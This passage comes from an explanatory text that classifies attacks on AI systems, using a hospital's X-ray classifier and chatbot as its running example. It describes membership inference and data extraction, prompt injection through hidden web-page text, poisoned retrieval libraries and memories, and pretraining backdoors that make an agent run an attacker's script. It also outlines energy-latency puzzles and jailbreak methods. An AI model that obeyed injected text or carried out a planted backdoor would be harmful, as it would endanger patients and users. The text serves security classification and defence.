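This attack could also work on a patient whose record the hospital never used, because the model has learned that carriers need a lower dose, which is true of carriers in general. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only the difference in the attacker's accuracy between patients in the training set and other people. If the attacker is right about 85% of the first group and 80% of the second, the advantage is 0.05. Only that 0.05 is harm to the training records. The rest comes from misusing medical knowledge, which the hospital can't remove without making the model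 worse at choosing doses.

The definition of a privacy attack still covers both groups, since private information about both has been revealed. But the "asset" column will be misleading unless it lists them separately, because better protection for the training records would help only the people in those records.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that any attacker with an advantage at attribute inference can use it to gain an advantage at membership inference. Nobody had proved the reverse, so attribute inference is probably harder.

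### Model inversion

Here the attacker starts with only the name of a class that the model recognises, not a record. To invert the X-ray model's "pneumonia" class, the attacker can start with a blank image, query the model for the probability of pneumonia, change the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeat. The result is an image that the model rates as very typical of pneumonia.

Fredrikson and colleagues also introduced model inversion, a name some papers use for attribute inference as well. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack produces images that represent a class and resemble the training images, but it cannot directly reconstruct the training images. If the training set contained images of 5,000 patients with pneumonia, the attacker would get something like a composite of those images, which need not match any one patient's.

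The harm to privacy therefore depends on how many people are in the class. Suppose the hospital also has a face recognition system at the staff entrance, with one class for each employee. The class "Dr Osei" contains only Dr Osei, so inverting it produces a likeness of a real person. Inverting a class of a manufacturer's unreleased products would expose a trade secret but no personal data.

An attacker needs much more information to recover an actual record. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that can recover one training example if the attacker has all the others, and another that works from the weights of certain small classifiers. The hospital would have a particular patient to notify after a reconstruction, but not after an inversion of the pneumonia class.

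### Training data extraction

Extracting training data from a language model can take very little effort. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending a blank email header 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an openly available model. The replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a large collection of a bankrupt energy company's messages in the model's training data.

The researchers could count the real addresses because they had the training data. An attacker without that data would need a way to tell the real addresses from plausible invented ones. In an early attack on the language model GPT-2, researchers did this with membership inference, which is another reason false positives matter.

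Two studies from 2026 used a more targeted design, and they seem to disagree. Both gave a model the text that came just before someone's email address or phone number in the training data, then checked whether the model produced the correct address or number.

| | Maricato (2026), in *Leak It* | Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* |
|---|---|---|
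| Largest model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | mGPT, 13 billion parameters |
| Data | 500 documents containing an email address or phone number | Addresses and numbers in 32 languages |
| Attempts | 32 random completions for each document | The model's single most likely completion |
| Check | The model must not give the same answer after unrelated text | The prompt must not already contain much of the answer |
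| Result | 16.6% of documents leaked | 1.08% of emails and 0.23% of phone numbers before the check, close to zero after it |

Maricato found that the share of documents leaked rose with the size of the model, from 5.6% for the smallest to 16.6% for the largest. The largest model leaked 36% of documents made of code or markup, compared with 12% of those in ordinary prose. Training on data without duplicates made no measurable difference.

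Luo and colleagues think that much apparent memorization is guessing. If a prompt mentions Anna Berg and her employer, a model can produce her work address without having seen it. Some of the phone numbers their model got right followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

Maricato's check doesn't fully answer this objection. Unrelated text would not mention Anna Berg, so a model that had merely guessed her address would pass as having memorised it. However, Luo and colleagues made only one attempt per prompt, and their check also excludes any address that the model had both memorised and could have guessed. The true figure for a model like Pythia probably lies somewhere between zero and 16.6%. Whether the model memorised or guessed the address may not matter much to Anna Berg if the stranger now has it, but it does matter for choosing a defence. Removing her record from the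 training data would stop the model from remembering the address but not from guessing it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measure how much apparent memorisation is guessing. They gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended, which it cannot have memorised. When the model had to complete only ten *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), it did so exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Email addresses and phone numbers are short, so claims that a model has memorised them call for caution.

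A model may have memorised more than an attacker could realistically extract. By one test, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A privacy assessment should start with the amount that can be extracted. The rest still poses a risk, because an attacker who already has a passage and can see the model's probabilities could use them to confirm that the passage was in the training data.

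A model's owner can't use a membership inference test as a substitute for a data extraction test, or the reverse. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference works and how easily an attacker can extract the data. In Maricato's experiments, membership tests based on sampling added nothing significant to what a simple classifier could tell from the text alone. Yet sampling from the same family of models produced exact personal details from 83 documents.

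The category of an extraction attack depends on what it recovers, not on the technique. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from a commercial model in *Extracting books from production language models*, which harms nobody's privacy.

### Leaks of user inputs and retrieved documents

A model can also reveal personal data that was never in its training set. The hospital's chatbot reads doctors' questions and retrieved passages, and it might also keep notes about each user from earlier conversations. An attacker can sometimes get this material just by asking for it, as with system prompts.

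Instructing a model to keep material secret may not be enough to protect it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave eight leading commercial models a secret number, told them to protect it, and then tried to work out the number from their answers to harmless, unrelated questions. It used the findings to design stronger attacks on stored memories about users, and also recovered full US Social Security numbers from an agent built like a commercial product. A filter that looks for the secret in each answer would presumably miss such leaks, because no single answer has to contain it.

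The company that runs the model is another possible attacker. One defence, which Mo and colleagues survey, is the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the rest of the machine while processing it. This would help a hospital that doesn't trust its supplier's staff, but it would not stop the chatbot from revealing one doctor's questions to another.

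### Differential privacy

Measures against overfitting reduce leaks from training data but guarantee nothing. Differential privacy is the one defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ in a single record, and A is the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set Y of possible models,

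Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y]

Changing one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values give stronger protection.

Developers usually achieve this by changing the training process. At each step they limit how much any one record can change the weights, then add random noise. The noise makes training slower and the model less accurate.

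The definition puts a direct limit on membership inference, because flagging a record is one of the outcomes that it covers. A test's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate:

| ε | Most members that any test can flag at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | no limit |

Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. The X-ray company could therefore train with ε = 0.26 to guarantee that nobody could reach the investigator's 0.30. Later researchers have found tighter limits, so the company could probably use a somewhat larger ε.

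Organisations often choose values of ε too large for the formula to guarantee much privacy. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census after studying how attackers could reconstruct people's answers from published statistics, and used ε = 19.61. In theory, that allows an outcome to become more than 300 million times as likely. The actual protection is probably much better, since the formula assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking it by experiment, for example by planting *canaries*, which are made-up records that are easy to recognise, and testing whether an attacker can detect them.

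A privacy guarantee can cover each scan or each patient. If it covers each scan and a patient contributed ten, that patient's privacy budget is ten times the budget for one scan. Knolle and colleagues note that patients often contribute several similar records, so a hospital should ask for a guarantee per patient.

Differential privacy applied only in training does not protect user inputs or retrieved documents. It also can't protect the model from copying. By definition, it hides what any one record contributed but deliberately keeps what the model learns from the records as a whole, which is what a rival copying the X-ray model wants. Vassilev and colleagues report that differential privacy has failed to stop property inference. The same reasoning explains this, since the share of discounted sales is a fact about all the records together.

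A copy of a differentially private model protects the patients' data as well as the original does, because nothing anyone does to the model afterwards can weaken the guarantee. A company that classes both personal data and the model itself as confidential therefore still needs a separate defence against copying of the model.

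## Attacks on integrity and availability: deceiving, tampering with and disabling a system

The fraudster who adds faint noise to a healthy scan causes a wrong reading without changing the X-ray model, whereas somebody who slips wrongly labelled scans into the training data changes the model itself. Both attacks compromise the integrity of the system's behaviour, but poisoning takes more work to repair. The company can deal with the noisy scan by correcting one reading. After poisoning, it has to find the bad records, retrain the model and recheck every reading the poisoned model gave.

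Integrity attacks divide into *deception*, which changes only the system's input, and *tampering*, which alters the system. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the system would return to normal if the attacker's input were removed. If it would still need repair, the attacker tampered with it.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What somebody has to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input, such as a scan | Nothing |
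| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | Nothing, unless the system stores the text |
| Planted documents | The library that a chatbot searches | The library and its index |
| Memory tampering | The notes that a chatbot keeps about its users | The notes |
| Data poisoning | The training data | The data, and then the model |
| Weight tampering | The model's weights | The weights |
| Code tampering | The software that trains or runs the model | The software, and perhaps everything it touched |

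### Changing what the system receives

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a deployed model makes a mistake. A simplified version of the X-ray model shows why tiny alterations can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel brightnesses by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and turns the score into a probability with the same formula as the model for missed appointments. One healthy scan has a score of −2, which means a 12% chance of disease. Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average size is 0.04.

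The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score slightly, and together they add up:

10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4

The new score is 2, so the model now outputs an 88% chance of disease. A doctor would see no difference between the two scans.

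Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which way to push each pixel. The simplest method, the *fast gradient sign method*, does this in one step. An attacker without the weights can develop the alteration on a copy of the model, or find one that works by querying the real model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

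Outside the laboratory, attackers often deceive AI systems without mathematical optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks for US state agencies with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers who studied a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages found about 100 deliberate evasions, mostly made by cropping, masking or blurring images, among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The definition of evasion should therefore cover any deliberate change to an input that makes the model get it wrong, because a definition based on the attack's mathematics would miss all of these cases.

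A language model receives the developer's prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one run of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Suppose the hospital's chatbot looks up a web page about a drug, and the page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to recommend twice the normal dose. The chatbot may follow it. The attacker doesn't need an account with the hospital, and the doctor who asked the question sees only the answer.

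The harm depends on what the injected text asks for, and the answers may stay correct. *OverThink* (2025) planted decoy puzzles in text that *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working before they answer, read while answering questions. The models gave the expected answers but used up to 46 times as many tokens on their working. In coding agents the increase was up to 12.7 times. The technique was the same as in the drug example, but this attack targeted availability and the budget of whoever paid for the tokens.

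### Changing the system itself

If the hospital's software saves the drug page to its guideline library, the deception becomes tampering, because the bad advice will come back in later answers. An attacker may need to plant very few documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question the attacker chose. Attackers can tamper with a chatbot's stored memory in the same way. An injected line could tell the chatbot to note that a certain doctor always wants the higher dose, and the note would outlast the conversation.

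Attackers can also go straight for the weights or the code. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, include two attacks that people who think only about data tend to overlook:

- *Rowhammer* is a hardware attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. If those bits belong to a model's weights, the model malfunctions. Researchers have also used the technique to extract information about a model, so it can harm intellectual property too.
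- *Code injection* hides a program inside a model file. When an engineer downloads the model and loads it, the program runs.

Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that neither has its own entry in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. An asset list would catch both, because anyone using it would check whether somebody could alter the weights or the software, by any method.

### Poisoning and backdoors

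Data poisoning comes in three kinds, which matter for classification because they do different damage:

- *Indiscriminate poisoning* makes the model worse at everything.
- *Targeted poisoning* makes it wrong about a few cases that the attacker picked, such as one person's scans.
- A *backdoor*, like the one in the advertisement filter, makes it misbehave only when its input contains a particular *trigger*.

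Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made larger models seem safer, because they are trained on more data and an attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

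The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, but only slowly.

Getting 250 documents into a training set is harder than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through web comments would survive collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Allowing for error, they put the figure between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which an automated commenting program could manage.

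Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also simple. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that would be more useful to a criminal. They trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change only the raw text used in the early stage of training. All the later training, which turned the model into an agent, used clean data.

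The attack worked much better on larger models. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents:

| Size of model (parameters) | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

A prompt counts as a success in these figures if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, so the 92.7% could come from a success rate as low as about 8% per try. Even that rate is alarming for an agent that many people use all day. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested only the models' abilities would find nothing wrong.

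Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer poisoned documents, 2,500, with a different and weaker type of trigger. The backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. With 20 times as many documents it worked on only 0.8%, which makes sense only as random variation between single training runs. The 2,500-document result therefore shows that the backdoor can survive, but gives little idea of how often it would work. Together with the 250 documents for gibberish, these results suggest that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the model has to learn.

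In the successful version, any file path containing the word "anthropic" triggered the backdoor, even if that path never appeared in the poisoned documents. A user's own request can contain such a path, so the attacker needs no control over later inputs. The hospital therefore could not rule out a partner clinic just because it supplied only training scans. It would have to ask whether the clinic could use a trigger that appears in later scans without the clinic's involvement, such as a mark that one brand of scanner prints on every image.

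### Slowing a system down or running up its bill

The oldest attack on availability is *flooding*, in which the attacker sends so many requests that everyone else has to wait. It requires no knowledge of machine learning. Suppose the X-ray service has just enough computing power for its customers. An attacker would have to send as many ordinary scans as all the customers combined to take up half of its time.

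An energy-latency attack gets the same result with far fewer requests by making each one use much more computation. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because how long they reason depends on the problem. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that would keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. In one version, puzzles averaging 60 tokens led ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to produce responses averaging about 17,000 tokens.

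They then simulated a server that handled one request at a time, and made 10% of the requests malicious. Operators can cap the length of a response, so the simulation tried four caps:

| Longest response allowed (tokens) | Ordinary requests handled per minute, before the attack | During the attack | Computing time taken by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| about 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
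| about 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| about 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

Under the highest cap, the attacker could take nearly half of the computing time by sending only 5% of the requests. A low cap limits the damage but also cuts off answers to honest users' hard questions.

The simulation was small, with 100 ordinary prompts and ten malicious ones, and its figures are only loosely consistent. Customers left with 36% of the computing time would normally get about 36% of their former service, not half. The ordinary prompts were also short factual questions, which one of the tested models answered in about 1,400 tokens on average, compared with about 12,700 for problems from a mathematics competition and about 19,700 for the attack puzzles. On a service whose customers mostly do mathematics, the attack would therefore stand out much less and do less harm. The similarity between the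 puzzles and mathematics problems also explains why the attack is hard to block. Filters that checked both the prompt and the start of the response caught 1.6% of the puzzles.

The same attack can hurt different people depending on who pays for the tokens. Many chatbots have a flat monthly fee, so the company that runs the model bears the cost of an expensive prompt. A business that rents a model usually pays per token. If the hospital pays $10 per million tokens and its chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day with 1,000 tokens of working each, it spends $20 a day. An injected web page that multiplied the working by 46 on every question would raise that to $920.

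The doctors would still get correct answers, perhaps after a longer wait, so this attack barely fits the definition of an availability attack as one that keeps people from getting a usable service. It fits the asset list better, because paid-for usage is an asset of a hospital that rents its models, and the attacker uses it up. Kiribuchi and colleagues similarly file "computational waste" under availability. A risk register should still record who pays, because a spending limit, once reached, protects the hospital's budget by shutting down its chatbot.

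### Tampering that disables a system

An attacker who can tamper with a model doesn't need to keep sending it prompts that take a lot of compute to answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes a poisoning attack that makes a language model respond endlessly when a trigger appears. The attack worked every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and later safety training did not remove it. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that made a reasoning model generate output endlessly by changing a single *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents one token inside the model.

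The rule for collapsing the asset-by-property grid is misleading here because it counts every altered asset under integrity. The attacker did alter the weights, but the harm is to users who can no longer get a response from the service. It makes more sense to record the loss in the availability cell for the working system, with the altered weights as the cause.

Indiscriminate poisoning can also disable a model by making it too inaccurate to be worth using. This seems to take far more poison than a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on increasingly contaminated text and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For a poisoned share ε of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

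Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. If a were 1.5, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to about a thirtieth. In this formula the damage depends on the share of poisoned text, whereas the success of the gibberish backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. Poisoning 1% of the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues would take about 2.6 billion tokens, some 6,000 times as many as their 250 documents contained. Ruining a large language model for everybody is therefore much harder than planting a trigger in it. Small models trained on private records may be easier targets. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Poisoning 8% of the records changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

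### Where integrity ends and availability begins

The warfarin model would still answer every question promptly, so it is unclear whether poisoning it is an attack on integrity or on availability. Vassilev and colleagues define availability as "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, which suggests that the poisoning harms only integrity. But Barreno and colleagues also counted an attack as one on availability if it caused enough errors to make a system useless, and *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) kept this older usage.

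Published schemes therefore differ on indiscriminate poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an availability attack, despite their definition. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat data poisoning as a threat to integrity, as do Siva Kumar and colleagues.

Consider three attacks on the hospital's classifier, which normally reads 95% of scans correctly and takes 0.2 seconds over each:

- *Sabotage:* poisoned training data brings accuracy down to 55%.
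- *The misread scan:* the classifier gets one scan wrong, which the attacker chose.
- *The slowdown:* each reading takes 6 seconds.

Attacks could be classified by the attacker's aim or by the observed effect. Under the first rule, an attack meant to produce a particular wrong output is an integrity attack, and one meant to make the service useless is an availability attack. Under the second, wrong answers fall under integrity, and late or missing answers fall under availability.

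| Attack | By the attacker's aim | By the observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Availability, if the attacker wanted a useless classifier | Integrity, as the answers are prompt but wrong |
| The misread scan | Integrity | Integrity, if anybody notices |
| The slowdown | Availability | Availability, if the delay matters |

Classifying an attack by its aim is easy in a hypothetical case, because whoever invents the attack also decides what the attacker wants. In a real incident, the hospital would find a batch of wrongly labelled scans without knowing why someone had mislabelled them. The attacker might have wanted to damage the whole system, or might have tried to hide one disease and damaged everything else by mistake.

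An attack's aim can also differ from its effect on the system. Suppose the hospital's software files a scan as "nothing found" if no reading arrives within 5 seconds. An attacker who wants a tumour missed can get that wrong output just by slowing the classifier down. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar mismatch under availability poisoning. Some industrial plants retrain their attack detectors on data from the plant, so an attacker can teach the detector to accept the signals of corrupted sensors. Real attacks then go unnoticed, so by aim this is an attack on integrity.

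Classifying attacks by their effects avoids guesses about motive, but the classification depends on when somebody looks and how people react. Suppose the hospital reads 200 scans a day and the sabotage raises the number of errors from 10 a day to 90. That is an integrity failure. If the doctors switch the classifier off a week later, the same rule makes it an availability failure, although the attacker has done nothing new. The misread scan would add only one error to the usual 10, so the hospital would probably never record it.

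Even the slowdown is hard to judge by its effect, which depends on the number of scans. It adds about 19 minutes of computing to a day with 200 scans, which few doctors would notice. But a screening programme with 20,000 scans a day could not keep up using one machine, which can read only 14,400 in 24 hours at 6 seconds per scan.

The gibberish backdoor is hard to classify under either rule. Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack. Anyone whose text contained the trigger would get no useful answer, but everyone else would get normal service. An attacker could use the same backdoored model to target one customer's documents or as many people as possible.

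The four definitions depend on whether people can still get a usable service, so the designer has to decide in advance what counts as usable. Accuracy alone is a poor measure. If 5% of scans show disease and a classifier is 95% accurate, an attacker could make it call every scan healthy without changing its accuracy, but it would be useless. The hospital could instead require the classifier to miss no more than 10% of diseased scans, call no more than 10% of healthy scans diseased, and take no more than 5 seconds per scan. Under these limits, the sabotage, the slowdown and the change that makes the classifier call every scan healthy would all be availability attacks. The misread scan would be an integrity attack, as would poisoning that made the classifier slightly worse but left it within the limits.

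It makes sense to group the sabotage with the slowdown because the hospital would discover and handle them in much the same way. Vassilev and colleagues note that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard measures of a model's performance, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. The hospital could catch the sabotage by regularly testing the classifier on scans with known diagnoses, and the slowdown by timing the answers. In either case, it would have its doctors read the scans until the system was repaired. Neither check would find the misread scan, and the hospital would have to identify the one patient who needs a second reading.

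Filing the sabotage under availability alone would leave out the patients whose scans the classifier misread before the hospital switched it off. A week of sabotage causes about 560 extra wrong readings, and doctors will have acted on some of them. The incident record therefore needs an integrity entry for the time when doctors still trusted the classifier and an availability entry for the time when it was off. The attacker's aim can go in a note once there is evidence of it.

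## Attacks that fit several categories or none

The hospital needed two entries to record the sabotage of its classifier, and many other attacks are just as hard to fit into a single category. Some fit none of the four. Most of the trouble comes from four confusions, and each calls for a different rule:

| Confusion | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One word covers several attacks | "Extraction" of a model, of training data or of a prompt | Name the thing that the attacker took or changed |
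| One attack causes several losses | A thief copies a model file that also reveals patients' data | Record every loss and mark one as primary |
| One attack prepares the way for another | A fraudster copies a model in order to design altered scans | Record each step for the loss it causes, and link the steps in order |
| The attack harms no asset on the list | A user talks a chatbot into explaining how to poison somebody | Compare the system's behaviour with written objectives, and record misuse under its own name |

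### One word, several attacks

The index in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has separate entries for model extraction, prompt extraction and data extraction. But the data extraction section discusses training data, documents that a chatbot retrieves, system prompts, and the model's weights and architecture. An attack recorded only as "data extraction" could therefore have exposed a patient's data or a company's model.

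European privacy regulators use "extraction" differently again. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the word mainly means working out personal data from the model itself, with little or no querying. Machine learning researchers usually use "model extraction" to mean nearly the opposite, an outsider copying a model by querying it. Suppose an engineer at the hospital tells its lawyer that a limit on queries has made extraction impractical. The engineer means that no competitor could copy the classifier by querying it. The lawyer might conclude that patients' data would be safe even if somebody stole the model file.

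*Inversion* has the same problem. Inverting a classifier can harm somebody's privacy, as it did with Dr Osei's face. Researchers also use the term for recovering a language model's hidden prompt from its outputs, which usually harms a company's intellectual property. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on image generators, PromptStealer, which recovers the prompt from a finished picture, including the words that set the style.

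Naming the object isn't enough to identify *tampering*, because the same change to the same weights can be an attack or routine maintenance. Suppose the published language model behind the hospital's chatbot refuses to discuss lethal doses of drugs. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call this *fine-tuning circumvention* when an attacker does it.

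| Who removes the refusals | On which copy | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, so that doctors can ask about overdoses | Its own, under a licence that allows changes | Not an attack |
| An intruder | The hospital's | Integrity: tampering with the weights |
| A criminal | One downloaded at home | Misuse |

Many common names for attacks have similar flaws. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on AI agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) complain that the field's vocabulary mixes up what carries an attack, how it works and what it achieves. In "tool poisoning", for example, the attacker writes instructions into the description that an agent reads when it chooses a tool, rather than corrupting training data.

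Describing an attack with a verb, an object and an owner avoids most of these misunderstandings. "Copied the weights of the hospital's classifier" and "recovered a patient's scan from the classifier's weights" are longer than "extraction", but readers are unlikely to confuse them.

### One attack, several losses

A thief who copies the weights of a hospital's classifier takes the hospital's intellectual property. Whether the thief also has patients' data depends on what someone could extract from the weights, and the test under European privacy law is much the same.

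In September 2024, the Irish data protection regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in December that it does not. Information about people in the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original records, and somebody may still be able to get it out. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case. Before they accept that a model is anonymous, the likelihood of each of these must be "insignificant":

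- somebody extracts personal data directly from the model
- somebody obtains personal data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A low average is therefore not enough if a few patients are badly exposed, as Knolle and colleagues found in medical models. Regulators must also consider people the owner never meant to have the model.

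Some defences protect much less once a thief has the model file. Filtering the classifier's answers in the hospital's software may keep outsiders from learning much by querying it, but the thief can run the stolen file without the filter. The EDPB points out that measures on a model's outputs may do nothing against somebody with direct access. It also says that testing a model against well-known attacks, such as membership inference or model inversion, can show only that the model resists those attacks.

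Companies can't yet predict how regulators will apply the EDPB's opinion on AI models. The lawyer Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects national regulators to diverge. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data at all. It is safer for the hospital to treat the weights as personal data unless it has good reason not to, based on its own tests.

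If the weights contain personal data, copying them without permission seems clearly to be a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, although the Irish regulator's questions did not cover theft. The hospital must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high, which the privacy software company TrustArc explains is a stricter test than the one for telling the regulator.

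The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal would also clarify when data counts as non-personal for a particular organisation, so the legal status of a set of model weights might depend on who holds them. On 20 August 2026 the proposal was still in committee and the 72-hour rule still applied, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* by the security company Bright Defense.

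The proposal would also create a single place to report data and cybersecurity incidents. The law firm White & Case (2026) expects this to have limited impact, because one incident can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws and the single reporting point would not cover them all. So a hospital may have to describe the same theft in different terms to different authorities.

Three days is a short time to find out whether a model has memorised anyone's data, because a strong membership inference test can require the hospital to train hundreds of shadow models. It makes sense for the hospital to run the tests before any theft and record the result, the attacks tried and the date in the asset-by-property grid, in the cell for disclosure of the classifier's weights.

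The GDPR counts unauthorised alteration or loss of personal data as a breach, so its 72-hour reporting rule can apply to attacks on integrity and availability as well as privacy.

### One attack as a step towards another

Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, such as evasion, so preventing extraction also makes the later attack harder.

It is better to record the theft of the hospital's classifier as a loss of intellectual property when it happens, even if the thief plans to use the copy to fool the original. The hospital will rarely know the thief's plans on the day it discovers the copying, and the thief might sell the file to several buyers who want different things. If somebody later uses the file to alter scans, the hospital can add an integrity loss and note that the theft made it possible.

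Some steps in an attack harm nobody. Attackers can use software to find strings of text that make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and strings that work on one model can work on others. An attacker can therefore develop a string on a model whose weights are public, then use it against a commercial model that customers can only query. Downloading the public model is lawful and does not harm its developer, so a classification should list it as part of the attacker's route and record no loss for it.

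The steps of an attack can also be far apart in time. Truong-Le and colleagues identified 34 attacks that plant material in an agent's memory or in the documents it searches, and 31 of them take effect only when the agent later retrieves the material. Suppose somebody plants a false guideline in the hospital's library in March, and the chatbot first quotes it in June. The incident record needs both dates, because the hospital has to check the chatbot's answers from June onwards but search the library for other documents planted from March onwards.

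The hospital may not find much published advice on cleaning up after an attack. Of the 452 defences that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repair what the attacker corrupted and two support recovery. Most of the others try to prevent or detect the attack.

### Misuse, and attacks that harm nothing on the list

Suppose a hospital employee asks the hospital's chatbot how to poison somebody without getting caught. The chatbot refuses, so the employee rephrases the request until it answers. Nobody has copied or altered a file, the chatbot runs at its usual speed, and the answer may well be correct. The person in danger isn't on the hospital's list of assets and likely victims.

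Vassilev and colleagues added misuse to their list of attackers' goals for cases like this. They define it as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Someone who gets a harmful answer just by asking has therefore not attacked the system. The definition does not specify the attacker's purpose, because the same methods work for many purposes.

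Attackers who use prompts have two main ways to make a model comply with harmful requests. One is to set its training to follow instructions against its training to refuse such requests, for example by telling it to begin its answer by agreeing. The other is to put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

The hospital could record the poisoning question as an attack on integrity, because the chatbot behaved in a way its operator did not intend. The same reasoning doesn't cover the criminal who downloads a model and removes its refusals at home, because the criminal operates that copy and it behaves as intended. Under the four definitions this is not an attack, although the developer's restrictions are gone and somebody may get hurt.

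A developer that publishes models or runs a public chatbot therefore needs a fifth heading for misuse. A hospital whose chatbot serves only its own staff can probably cover misuse with a note under integrity. Asking whether the user got what they wanted usually helps to tell misuse from other integrity attacks. The planted page is an ordinary integrity attack because the doctor who read its drug dose did not get what they wanted. The request about poison is misuse because the member of staff got the answer they asked for.

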